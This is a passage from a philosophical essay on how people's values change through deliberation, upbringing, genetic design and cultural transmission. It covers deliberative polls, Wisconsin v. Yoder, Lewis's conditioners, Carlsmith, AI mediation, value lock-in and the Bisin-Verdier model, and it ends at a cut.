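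The researchers looked for the line that fitted the largest share of participants and compared that share before and after the weekend. In Lena's family, it rose from two thirds to everyone. Two thirds is the lowest possible share for three options if nobody is indifferent between any of them. Any given line fits four of the six ways to rank three dishes, so even random rankings would fit fairly well. The minimum falls to one third for four options and two fifteenths for five.

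Nine polls provided rankings on thirteen issues. The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose most, from 52 to 80 per cent, when people in and around New Haven, Connecticut, discussed whether neighbouring towns should share their tax revenue. The average rise was 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention. The share did not rise on average on the three most prominent issues (the British monarchy, an Australian republic and New Haven's airport). List and colleagues suggest that people had already talked about these issues enough to see them in similar ways.

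Participants' agreement on a first choice increased on only four of the thirteen issues. For example, before one Texan electricity company's poll, 69 per cent of those who named a first choice wanted to build wind or solar plants. Afterwards 29 per cent did, and 51 per cent put energy conservation first. Participants were more divided over their first choice, but more of their rankings fitted a common line.

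An experiment within the New Haven poll helps show what caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and tax sharing second, and the rest did the reverse. In each half, rankings on tax sharing changed mostly or entirely around the time the group discussed it, so the discussion probably mattered more than the reading beforehand. The share also rose more among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend, by 15 points compared with 5. This is weaker evidence, since people who learn a lot about electricity policy may differ from the rest in other ways.

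The practical benefit was smaller than the theory might suggest. The weekends of deliberation may have made circular majority preferences less likely, but there were none to remove, because on all thirteen issues one option could already beat or tie with each of its rivals before anyone deliberated.

A common line also doesn't show that people's values have improved. Suppose Lena's family had talked about money instead, and lined up the dishes by price, from lentils, the cheapest, to fish, the most expensive. If this had led Lena to rank the roast above the fish, and the others had kept their rankings, the roast would have beaten each of the other dishes by two votes to one. Again, nobody's first choice would have changed. Whoever chooses the topic of conversation or writes the briefing materials may therefore influence which compromise wins. Some issues also don't fit on a single line, as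 when people care about animals, money and custom at once.

Three of the Texan polls came closer to measuring values, because participants also ranked broad goals. In one of them, the share who put environmental quality first rose from 14 to 34 per cent, while the share who put the use of renewable resources first fell from 45 to 27 per cent. The total for the two goals barely changed, from 59 to 62 per cent, so many of these people may have cared about the environment all along and learned over the weekend that renewable energy was only one way to protect it. In another company's poll, the share who put environmental quality first hardly moved, while the share who put avoiding dependence on any one resource first rose from 15 to 45 per cent. That, too, looks more like a lesson about running an electricity company than a change in values. List and colleagues compared only the answers before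 and after deliberation, so their results don't show whether the new rankings lasted.

### A weekend in Dallas

The best-known deliberative poll on divisive issues is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* It brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in mixed groups of about thirteen. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same poll questions but did not attend.

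Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of these at the start. On each of the 26, at least 15 per cent of Republicans were at one end of the scale, at least 15 per cent of Democrats were at the other, and most of the rest of each party leaned towards their own party's end.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) found that the two parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. Stanford News (2021) reported significant movement on 19, and Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* claims it for all 26. The figure of 20 is the safest because it comes from a peer-reviewed article that defines the change it measured. Some shifts were very large. Republicans' support for the toughest immigration proposals, for example, moved by as much as 40 percentage points. The comparison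 group hardly changed.

Fishkin and colleagues also combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. They asked the same questions again in July 2020:

| Issue area | Before the weekend | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
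| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change did not last. On immigration, participants moved 1.2 points but kept only about 0.3 of that. Health care is the exception in the table, but the lasting effects on policy views seem to disappear when the researchers compare participants with people who stayed at home.

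Fishkin and colleagues do not think this defeats the purpose of a deliberative poll. They want to know what the public would recommend after hearing the arguments, and the answer can be useful to a government even if the participants later drift back. This is a reasonable defence of the poll as consultation, but it doesn't support the hope that deliberation will improve people's values, because a value that fades within ten months is hardly a lasting standard. The pattern is closer to the temporary shifts that Kiley and Vaisey found in adults' survey answers.

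A year later, the participants still differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement. Persuasion adds that participants voted overwhelmingly in line with the policy views they had held after deliberating. This is hard to reconcile with the table unless the weekend affected how people chose a candidate even after their views on individual policies had drifted back. Taking one's duties as a citizen more seriously may itself be a change in values, and if so, it is the most plausible one in this study.

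The shifts in policy views may reflect changes in beliefs or changes in values. Stanford News reports that attitudes changed as people learned how a proposal would affect others in the room. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, thought they had begun to develop empathy. A participant who had always cared about keeping families together might have learned that a deportation rule would split up the family of a man at her table, which would change her belief about the rule but not her values. Or she might have started to care about people she had previously ignored, which would be a change in values. We cannot tell from the survey which of these happened. But participants moved to the left on immigration and to the right on the economy, which suggests that they were judging particular proposals. A general increase in compassion would more naturally have moved them the same way on both.

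In *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, Landwehr argues that deliberative theory has a similar problem, because it tends to treat preferences as if they were beliefs and so neglects interests that stay the same whatever people learn. A farmer who depends on migrant workers and a builder who competes with them could leave Dallas with the same information and still want different laws.

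Elster gives a reason not to make self-improvement the aim of such a meeting. He thinks the benefits of taking part in politics are by-products, like the satisfaction of a chess player who is trying to win. If the villagers met about the feast only to become better people, they would have little reason to take the discussion seriously. The voters in Dallas had no power to decide anything, but they were at least discussing real proposals from presidential candidates and others.

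### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in Colorado that had the opposite result. In it, 63 people met in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, talked with each other, as did people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one.

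The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, so the gap between the cities widened. Such shifts are called group polarisation. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Preference falsification can't easily explain these changes, because people's anonymous answers changed too.

Polarisation can happen even if everyone is honest and reasonable. Suppose six neighbours who lean towards ending the pig feast each know two arguments for ending it and one for keeping it, and no two of them know the same argument. Once they have shared everything, each knows twelve arguments for ending the feast and six for keeping it. The difference between the two sides has grown from one argument to six, so all of them may reasonably become more confident. If six neighbours who lean the other way had joined them, the totals would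 have been eighteen on each side.

People also become surer of an opinion when others share it, and some adjust their views to keep their standing in the group. Elster feared this kind of conformity, and said he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it.

The Colorado study was small, and Schkade and colleagues measured opinions straight after the discussions, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. The Dallas results make it unwise to assume that they did. Civil unions and affirmative action involve values such as equality and respect for tradition, but the groups could have become more extreme without changing their values, by collecting one-sided facts or growing more confident. So the study gives no better evidence of a change in values than America in One Room does. It does show that reasoning together can move a group's opinions further from those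 of people outside it.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that each Dallas group heard from both parties, while the Colorado groups were like-minded by design. The Dallas groups were mixed because the organisers assigned people to them at random from a national sample.

The two events also differed in other ways. In Dallas, participants spent a whole weekend together, with balanced briefing materials, trained moderators and access to experts who disagreed with one another. The Colorado groups had short discussions without this support. Schkade and his colleagues also asked the groups to try to reach a decision, whereas participants in deliberative polls aren't asked to reach consensus and give their opinions in confidential questionnaires. People in a group that is trying to agree have a reason to conform. Comparing the two studies can't show which of these differences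 mattered most.

*Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019), a Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund, compared like-minded groups that talked freely with like-minded groups that had a facilitator and rules for discussion. The free discussions made opinions more extreme, and the rules reduced this effect, so a mixed group is not the only safeguard against it. Information seems to have little effect on its own. Fishkin and colleagues report that earlier deliberative polls found little or no change among people who received only the briefing materials.

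Everyday conversation usually resembles the Colorado discussions more than the Dallas ones, because people mostly talk about politics with others who live nearby and agree with them, and nobody moderates. Friedman's chosen communities can have the same weakness, since members who share a doubt may become more confident in it than their reasons justify. Belonging to several groups that disagree with one another would give members some protection against this.

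### Machines as mediators

Skilled moderators are expensive, so some researchers have tried using AI instead. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the best-known attempt, a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements on behalf of the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

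More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the system would do better than a professional.

The procedure leaves out much of what Habermas and Kitcher had in mind. Members write to a machine instead of questioning one another, so they have little opportunity for the mutual engagement Kitcher requires. They may endorse a statement because it is well written or vague enough to suit everyone. The experiments measured members' agreement with statements and their positions on public questions, both of which can change without any change in values.

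Later research gives further reasons for caution about AI mediation. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it. If people sceptical of AI stay away, the discussion loses their viewpoint. In their 2026 writing experiments, Röttger and colleagues found that AI versions of people's opinions made the writers seem more alike. The experiments did not test mediation, but a mediator with the same tendency could hide the disagreements that the group most needed to discuss.

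Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) make a much more ambitious proposal in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They want governments, companies and powerful AI systems to act on the "will of humanity", which they define as everyone's considered judgements about possible futures. They accept that acting on so many judgements requires a rule for combining them, but they do not commit to one. The choice of rule matters as much as it does in Lena's family, because people who have listened carefully to one another may still want different things.

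## May the living choose the values of later generations?

People not yet born cannot take part in any deliberation, however well organised. Yet each generation strongly influences what the next will value, mostly by raising children.

### A right to an open future

A newborn has no values for anyone to respect. If Lena has a daughter, Mira, she will have to teach her something about honesty, animals and other people long before Mira can judge any of it. If Lena taught her nothing, Mira would pick up her values from the neighbours. So parents can't avoid influencing their children's values, but they can leave some choices for their children to make as adults.

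The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made this idea famous in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. Small children cannot yet exercise some rights that adults have, such as the right to choose a religion, but other people can violate those rights in advance. For example, cutting off a baby's legs violates her later right to walk down the street, even though she can't walk yet. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust", because adults must keep them safe until the child grows up.

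How much this requires depends on how open the future has to be. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2014), distinguishes three versions of the right:

- A weak version protects only the child's developing ability to make choices.
- A moderate version also gives her a reasonable range of skills and options.
- A strong version protects every option she might permissibly choose as an adult, as far as this is feasible.

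Feinberg sometimes wrote as if he meant the strong version, which is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children’s Rights* gives the example of a gifted child whose intensive musical training rules out other careers. Keeping every career open would rule out the training, and she might have loved the life it led to. A child is also not harmed by never learning most of the instruments in an orchestra.

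The moderate version is more plausible, but Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning does not support it. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he would have refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A baby has not decided anything, so there is no decision to respect. The legs example is also misleading, because cutting them off would be wrong even if the baby were never going to walk. Millum concludes that we need other moral reasons to determine which skills and options parents owe a child, and that the right to an open future adds nothing to those reasons.

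This is a good objection to deriving children's rights from adults' rights. But a simpler reason to keep some options open is that the adult will have to live with the results. If Lena never let Mira learn to read, she would harm the woman Mira became, whether or not she violated that woman's autonomy in advance. This reason doesn't determine how many options are enough, so Millum is right that we can't settle disputes just by invoking an "open future".

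Upbringing affects what a child will want as well as what she will be able to do. A girl who grows up believing that actors are wicked may never consider becoming one, even if she is free to. Feinberg recognised that parents help shape the person who later chooses. But he thought a child could still become self-determining if she took a growing part in her own development, so that who she was at each stage helped shape who she became next.

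### Parents and citizens

Parents usually know their children better than any official does, and care more about them. They also can't live with a child and hide what they value. Mira would notice if Lena was horrified by cruelty, whatever Lena had decided to teach her. The legal philosopher Charles Fried went further and treated forming a child's values as an extension of parents' right to run their own lives. But a child is another person, so Fried assumes the authority he is supposed to justify.

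Peter Vallentyne argues in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) that people who hold rights over a child must ensure that their holding those rights is in the child's best interest. On this view, parents have far fewer rights than most people think. Lena still would not have to hide her values, because growing up with a mother who has convictions may well be good for Mira.

In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political theorist Amy Gutmann divides authority over education among parents, citizens and professional educators, so that neither parents nor the state have sole control. Gutmann (1993), in *Democracy & democratic education*, calls her ideal "conscious social reproduction", meaning that citizens deliberately shape the society that will follow them. They do so through democratic deliberation, within two limits. *Republican Citizenship* (1988), a review of *Democratic Education*,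 explains that the principle of nondiscrimination forbids excluding any child from an education adequate for citizenship, and the principle of nonrepression forbids policies that stifle children's critical abilities.

The living may therefore shape the next generation's values, as long as that generation will be able to question those values and shape its own society. The limits apply to majorities as well as minorities. A government that used textbooks to win approval, as China's did, would break the second limit if it also discouraged students from questioning what they read. Gutmann (2021), in *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship*, also criticises groups that treat children as mere vehicles for passing on power or culture.

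Gutmann does not claim that this ideal is neutral. She accepts that no values suit all cultures equally well. She argues only that people from many cultures can defend the values she proposes. A community that wants its children to obey and to live apart from the outside world has reason to see the schools she recommends as a threat.

### The Amish families of Green County

Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy belonged to Amish churches in Green County, Wisconsin, and kept their children out of high school. The children were 14 and 15 and had finished the eighth grade, but state law required them to attend school until 16. A local court fined each father five dollars. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

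The Amish accepted some schooling because they wanted their children to be able to read the Bible, run a farm and deal with outsiders. But they thought high schools taught competition and worldly success, while they valued manual work, the welfare of the community and a life apart from the world. High school would also take children away in the years before they decided whether to accept adult baptism and its duties. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, testified that compulsory attendance could eventually destroy their communities.

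Before the trial, the families' lawyer suggested a compromise that Pennsylvania already used, in which Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week and worked at home the rest of the time. Wisconsin's superintendent refused because he did not consider this equivalent to an ordinary education.

The Supreme Court ruled for the families on grounds of religious freedom. It accepted that states have a strong interest in education, but thought one or two more years of school would do little for children who had already had eight and were learning to farm. It also noted that the Amish supported themselves and generally obeyed the law. The Court said that few other groups could have made such a case, and that someone who rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did, would not have qualified. The ruling therefore did not give parents a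 general right to bring up children as they like.

Wisconsin feared that some parents would prevent their children from making an intelligent choice between Amish life and the outside world. The Court answered that forcing the children to attend high school would give the state a large part in deciding their religious future. Both fears were reasonable. Two years in high school may lead a teenager to want things that no Amish farmer wants. If she spends those years on the farm instead, she may never find out whether she would have wanted them.

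Justice William Douglas objected that the other justices had considered only the parents and the state. He pointed out that a child might want to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would then have to break with Amish tradition. If the child was mature enough to have a view, the courts should ask for it before exempting the parents. Yoder's daughter Frieda, who was 15, had testified that she left school only because of her religion, so Douglas agreed with the ruling in her father's case. He dissented in the other two fathers' cases because nobody had asked their children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, for their views.

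The majority replied that the state was prosecuting the parents, that the children were not parties to the case, and that the state had never claimed the parents were acting against their children's wishes. The majority did not decide what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school. Bandman (2001) says in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* that the case shows what happens to a 15-year-old who is denied the right to decide on her education. But Frieda agreed with her parents, and nobody knows what Barbara wanted.

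Douglas was surely right that the courts should have asked the children. But asking mainly helps a child who already disagrees with her parents. Frieda cited a religion her community had taught her, at a trial in which her father was a defendant. Her answer would be better evidence if she had had a real chance to answer differently, and the same is true of a later self's approval of a change.

Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, thought the state could also try to prepare children for lives they might choose later. He noted evidence that many left the Amish faith when they came of age. Douglas cited estimates of 30 per cent in one Pennsylvania church and up to 50 per cent elsewhere. If those figures are right, an Amish upbringing did not fix a child's values for life. But those who left had to earn a living with eight years of school. By the moderate version of the open future,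 the ruling was acceptable if most of them managed this without great hardship. Otherwise, there was less reason to exempt the Amish.

### Lewis's conditioners

Amish parents had limited power. Their children met outsiders, and many later left. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis imagined people who could shape later generations without such limits. His argument has four main steps:

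- When people gain power over nature, some of them gain power over others. Someone who owns an aeroplane, for example, can refuse to carry people or can bomb them.
- Each generation has power over later ones, because it shapes the world they grow up in. Later generations have limited this power by rebelling against tradition.
- Suppose one generation learned to give its descendants any character it chose, through eugenics and scientific education. They would not rebel, because it would have decided what they wanted.
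- Only a few members of that generation would control these methods. A few hundred people could then rule billions who had not yet been born.

Lewis called these few hundred people the conditioners. He argued that later generations might have wonderful machines but would be weaker than their ancestors, because the conditioners would have decided in advance how later generations would use those machines.

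The first step is too simple. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith points out that selling people telephones is not a form of power comparable to bombing them, and that one person can gain power without another losing any. But he accepts that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others, and the later steps depend only on that.

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, and Lewis did not object to that. He believed in an objective moral law, recognised by cultures around the world, which he called the Tao. A teacher who accepts this law is also bound by it, and passes on what he received. Lewis compared such teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would be more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

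One of Lewis's examples is a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is sharing what he takes to be the truth, which Lewis called initiation. If he doesn't believe it but finds it useful for young men to be willing to die, he is only conditioning his son.

The conditioners would regard every sense of duty as something they could manufacture, so they would have no moral law to guide them in choosing which one to produce. Lewis expected them to fall back on their own impulses, probably the desire for pleasure. Humanity's final victory over nature would then put everyone under the control of whatever impulses nature had happened to give the conditioners.

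Lewis's contrast is useful even to people who doubt that the Tao exists. Lena's grandmother lived by the compassion she taught, and someone who recommends sacrifices he would never make deserves suspicion. But the contrast helps us identify cynics more than fanatics. The leader of Elsa's cult may sincerely love jazz and consider himself bound to serve it. If he was also right about jazz, then by Lewis's standard he would be initiating Elsa even though he drugged her.

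### Is influence without a moral law tyranny?

Carlsmith agrees that if there is an objective moral law, losing sight of it would be a disaster. But Lewis says almost nothing about what people should do if there isn't one. Even if all influence would be tyranny without such a law, that is no reason to think the law exists. Believing in it anyway wouldn't help, because rulers who wrongly thought that a higher law authorised them would find it harder to notice that they were tyrants.

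Lewis's argument also seems to condemn many people besides the conditioners. If nobody may shape another person's values without a moral law, then in a world without one, parents, friends and novelists are petty tyrants. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion but thinks it points to a difficulty for anti-realists. They can help someone see what follows from values she already has. But if two people disagree about what ultimately matters, it is not obvious how persuading one of them differs from simply causing her values to change.

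The difficulty is greater with young children. Suppose Lena wants to teach Mira to share but worries that Mira may be an egoist at heart, who would despise sharing if she thought it over. Mira's values are not yet settled, so there may be no fact about this to discover. Carlsmith describes a child as something between a lump of clay and a finished agent, and thinks adults are partly clay too.

He begins his reply by distinguishing between creating a mind and altering one that already exists. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You can divert it towards another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be very glad to exist. Diverting it doesn't override Alice's wishes, because she doesn't exist. If she already existed, breaking into her house and changing her brain while she slept would be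 quite different.

Carlsmith adds, following Parfit, that our influence on future generations almost always changes which people will be born, because most large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children.

His other main point is that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it, a view called compatibilism. Suppose Bob receives a machine that can produce either joy or paperclips, and his creator knows he will choose joy. Bob can still think for as long as he likes and do whatever he most wants. Carlsmith also asks readers to imagine learning that a powerful being created them because their values would serve its goals. They would be as free as before to leave their jobs or join a circus. If compatibilism is right, a generation can influence what its descendants want without making them less free.

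This answers Lewis's claim that people are slaves if somebody else chose their values, but it doesn't show that choosing them is harmless. Carlsmith's own example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Each copy would be as free and as glad to exist as Bob. But the dictator made them that way, so their gladness is no evidence that he chose well.

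Choosing someone's first values also differs from stopping her from revising them. Bob's creator could leave him among people who disagree with him or make sure he never meets any. Isolating him comes much closer to what Lewis feared, even if Bob starts with the same values either way. Carlsmith's distinction also doesn't settle how to raise a child. Mira already exists when Lena starts to teach her, so Lena is altering a mind, though one with few settled wishes to override.

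For people who already exist, Carlsmith relies on familiar standards such as informed consent, and he thinks the method of changing their values matters too. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He thinks these standards would still apply if there were a true morality, since a Christian can believe her religion is true and still reject the Inquisition.

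Carlsmith allows exceptions in self-defence and the defence of others. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to fire, but only because of the attempted murder. It would be wrong to fire the same dart at a peaceful neighbour who likes paperclips.

Carlsmith's essay is partly about AI systems, whose developers sometimes say they are creating a Bob. He doubts this because training repeatedly adjusts a system that may already have values of its own. If such systems matter morally, some of this training could resemble changing Alice's brain.

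Carlsmith also thinks the conditioners could make decisions without the Tao. They could refuse to give their descendants a love of cruelty because they care about joy, which cruelty would destroy. Lewis would object that they would be using their values to judge those same values. Carlsmith replies that they would be using their present values to judge which values others should have in future, and that this involves no confusion. He is right, but people with terrible values could use the same method just as confidently. This may be one reason he wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice.

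Chance, natural selection and other people would shape later generations' values even if the living made no deliberate choice. Carlsmith sees no general reason to prefer these influences to deliberate choice, although he admits that natural forces do not dominate or oppress anyone.

### Designed descendants

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas objected to parents using genetic technology to give their children particular talents or characters. He accepted its use to prevent serious disease, since one can presume the child would consent. He thought design would damage a child's relationship with the people who designed her, even if her genes did not control everything she did.

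Suppose Lena wants her daughter Mira to be a musician. If Lena makes her take lessons, Mira can complain, refuse to practise and eventually decide that the lessons were a mistake. If Lena instead selects Mira's genes for musical talent, she acts before Mira can object. Habermas feared that someone whose genes were chosen this way would find it harder to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her designer's equal.

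A common reply is that nobody chooses an ordinary upbringing either. Mira doesn't choose her first language, her village or the stories she hears at three, and she can't undo their effects by arguing. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) that if parents may produce a trait by changing a child's surroundings, they may also produce it by changing her genes. Mira might even find it easier to ignore a genetically engineered talent than to forget ten years of compulsory practice.

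Others appeal to Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. According to *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, people have invoked this right against cloning, genetic selection and genetic engineering, but there is considerable dispute about how these would threaten it. Giving a child a talent for music seems to add an option, but giving her a disposition to obey would be harder to defend, because it could stop her from using the options she had.

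Agar's reply shows that an influence isn't wrong just because the child didn't choose it. But Habermas cared about whether the child could contest the influence. An upbringing takes years, and a child who resists can change what her parents do next. This is a reason to be cautious about any influence that is complete before the child can object, including genetic design and religious or political training in infancy. For now, Lena could not choose Mira's values through genetic design. Twin studies suggest that genes influence values, but they don't identify genes that would make a child compassionate.

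### Spreading values on purpose

People can also try to influence distant generations by changing what adults value now, in the hope that they will pass the change on. Brian Tomasik, a writer who prioritizes reducing suffering, argued for this in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk* (2013). He reasoned that almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so other people will work on that anyway. Far fewer care about the suffering of wild animals, for example, so someone who does may achieve more by spreading that concern.

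Suppose Lena thinks a future in which humanity takes animals seriously would be worth 100, a future with ordinary values 10 and extinction 0. She puts humanity's chance of survival at 90 per cent, and the chance that a surviving humanity will take animals seriously at 5 per cent. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.145 to the expected value of the future, while raising the chance of concern for animals by the same amount would add 0.81, more than five times as much.

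But if Lena thought a future with ordinary values was worth 80, the first change would add 0.81 and the second only 0.18. So the comparison depends heavily on how bad she thinks other people's values are, and on how hard each percentage point is to gain.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took the other side in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). One of his concerns is that people with different values can waste resources competing with each other. If Lena's friends spend a million on a campaign for animals and livestock farmers spend a million promoting traditional farming, the campaigns may cancel out. Both groups would have done better to spend the money on something they both wanted, such as preventing pandemics. He also doubted that advocacy now would have much effect on what people value after a long period of further thought.

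The first argument works best against campaigns that depend on money and repetition. Campaigns that give people reasons need not cancel out, because one side may have better reasons. Defenders of the slave trade were rich and also published pamphlets, but the abolitionists won over much of the British public. Christiano's second argument seems stronger. If people go on reflecting freely, an advocate's influence will probably fade unless they would have come to agree with her anyway. Her influence may last if they stop reflecting, but then nobody will be able to correct her mistakes.

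### Could one generation's values last?

Lewis set his dominant generation in the hundredth century, but some recent writers think it could be ours. The most recent detailed case is in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), which includes the essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*. MacAskill argues that near-term events could have lasting effects on how well the long-run future goes, even if humanity survives.

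He groups the possible mechanisms into those that would give people greater control over the future and those that would reduce disruption. Institutions run by advanced AI could keep pursuing the goals their founders gave them. Rulers who did not age would not need successors, and people who could design new minds could choose their supporters. Some causes of past upheavals might also disappear. If technology eventually stopped advancing, no new invention would upset the balance of power, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals.

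*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how technology could lock in a set of values. Digital storage can preserve a detailed description of someone's values almost perfectly, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. AI systems could then enforce those values without growing tired or changing sides. Finnveden and his colleagues think an institution that used these methods could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it.

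Its founders would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill calls it "lock-in escape velocity" when a group holds power long enough to gain new means of holding it even longer. Suppose a regime has a 20 per cent chance of falling in its first decade. If that risk stayed the same every decade, the regime would have about an 11 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost none of lasting a thousand years. If the risk halved every decade, to 10 per cent, then 5 and so on, the regime would have about a 65 per cent chance of never falling.

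The argument therefore requires the risk to keep falling towards zero. A regime with a steady 1 per cent risk of ending each decade would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. Accidents, quarrels among the rulers and faults in the AI systems might each keep the risk at that level or above. No regime so far has come close to eliminating these threats, though MacAskill argues that future regimes would have tools that earlier ones lacked.

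Another doubt is about what would last, because the words of a value can survive while people disagree about what they mean. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the free exercise of religion long before most people saw a need for universal schooling. In 1972, Supreme Court justices disagreed about what it meant for three families who would not send their children to high school. A regime that preserved the word "compassion" for a million years would face such disputes too. It might consult preserved copies of its founders' minds, but if Ammann is right about new situations, the copies would have to form new values to answer.

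Lock-in this century is even less certain, because it depends on AI becoming capable and reliable enough to run such institutions, and on somebody gaining enough power to use it this way. Experts disagree widely about when AI might reach that point. But even a small chance of lock-in could matter a lot. MacAskill considers a case in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but would then achieve only a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. Eliminating every threat to survival would add 2 per cent of that value, while ensuring that a surviving humanity reached the best future would add 72 per cent.

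These figures are illustrative, and MacAskill admits that it may be harder to improve the future than to protect it. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit ourselves now to one vision of the future and fix its values in place, because we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. One measure he discusses is making commitments explicitly temporary, so that later people would have to decide for themselves whether to renew them.

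## Do values left to spread by themselves converge, diverge or drift?

If today's commitments expire, later people will decide whether to renew them, using values they mostly picked up from parents, teachers and neighbours. Nobody plans the overall result. Economists and anthropologists have worked out what happens when values spread this way for many generations, and researchers have surveyed values around the world since 1981. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this unplanned process served humanity well for thousands of years but has recently broken down.

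### Parents who try harder in a minority

In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) imagine a population with two types of people, a and b. Each parent has one child. Parents of type a pass on their type directly with probability d_a, and parents of type b with probability d_b. A child who doesn't get their type directly from their parent copies an adult picked at random from the whole population.

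Suppose a district has 100 families, and 20 of them are vegetarian, which is type a. Vegetarian parents succeed with probability 0.6 and meat-eating parents with probability 0.2. On average:

- Vegetarian parents pass on their type to 12 of their 20 children. The other 8 copy someone at random, and 1.6 of them become vegetarians anyway.
- Meat-eating parents pass on their type to 16 of their 80 children. The other 64 copy someone at random, and 12.8 of them become vegetarians.

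The next generation therefore has 26.4 vegetarians per hundred. In general, if q is the share of type a, the share one generation later is

q + q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b).

Here that is 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.264. (Bisin and Verdier write the rule for continuous time.) Random copying does not favour either type, so a type grows if its parents succeed more often than the other type's. If the two probabilities never changed, the whole population would eventually become vegetarian.

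But the probabilities may change, because parents choose how hard to try to pass on their values. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values, which they call imperfect empathy. A vegetarian father, for example, may feel sorry for a daughter who enjoys eating meat. All parents therefore want children who share their values. Parents in a small minority have to do more at home to achieve this than parents in a large majority, whose children are likely to pick up the same values from other people.

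The simplest version sets d_a at 1 − q and d_b at q, so each group tries harder the smaller it is. With 20 per cent vegetarians, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the share rises to 29.6 per cent in the next generation and about 38 per cent in the one after, then keeps moving towards half. A share that started at 80 per cent would fall towards half. Bisin and Verdier prove that both types survive whenever each group's success rate falls steadily as the group grows and reaches zero once everyone belongs to it.

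The two groups need not end up equal in size. If meat-eaters tried only half as hard as vegetarians would at the same share of the population, the population would settle at two thirds vegetarian. The balance depends on how strongly each group of parents feels, not on which group is right about meat. Bisin and Verdier also show that parents put too much effort into the contest, because some of each group's effort only offsets the other's. Christiano had the same worry about rival campaigns to spread values.

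In a later survey, *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, Bisin and Verdier explain that much of this research began with evidence that ethnic and religious traits persist across generations. The Amish fathers who kept their children out of high school were doing what the model predicts of a small minority. But the result depends on parents being able to make up for what society doesn't teach, and sometimes they can't. A mother who speaks a minority language may find it harder to pass on when no other child in the street speaks it. If each group's success rate equalled its share of the population (d_a = q and d_b = 1 − q), a minority of 20 per cent would shrink to about 10 per cent in one generation.

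### Copying the majority

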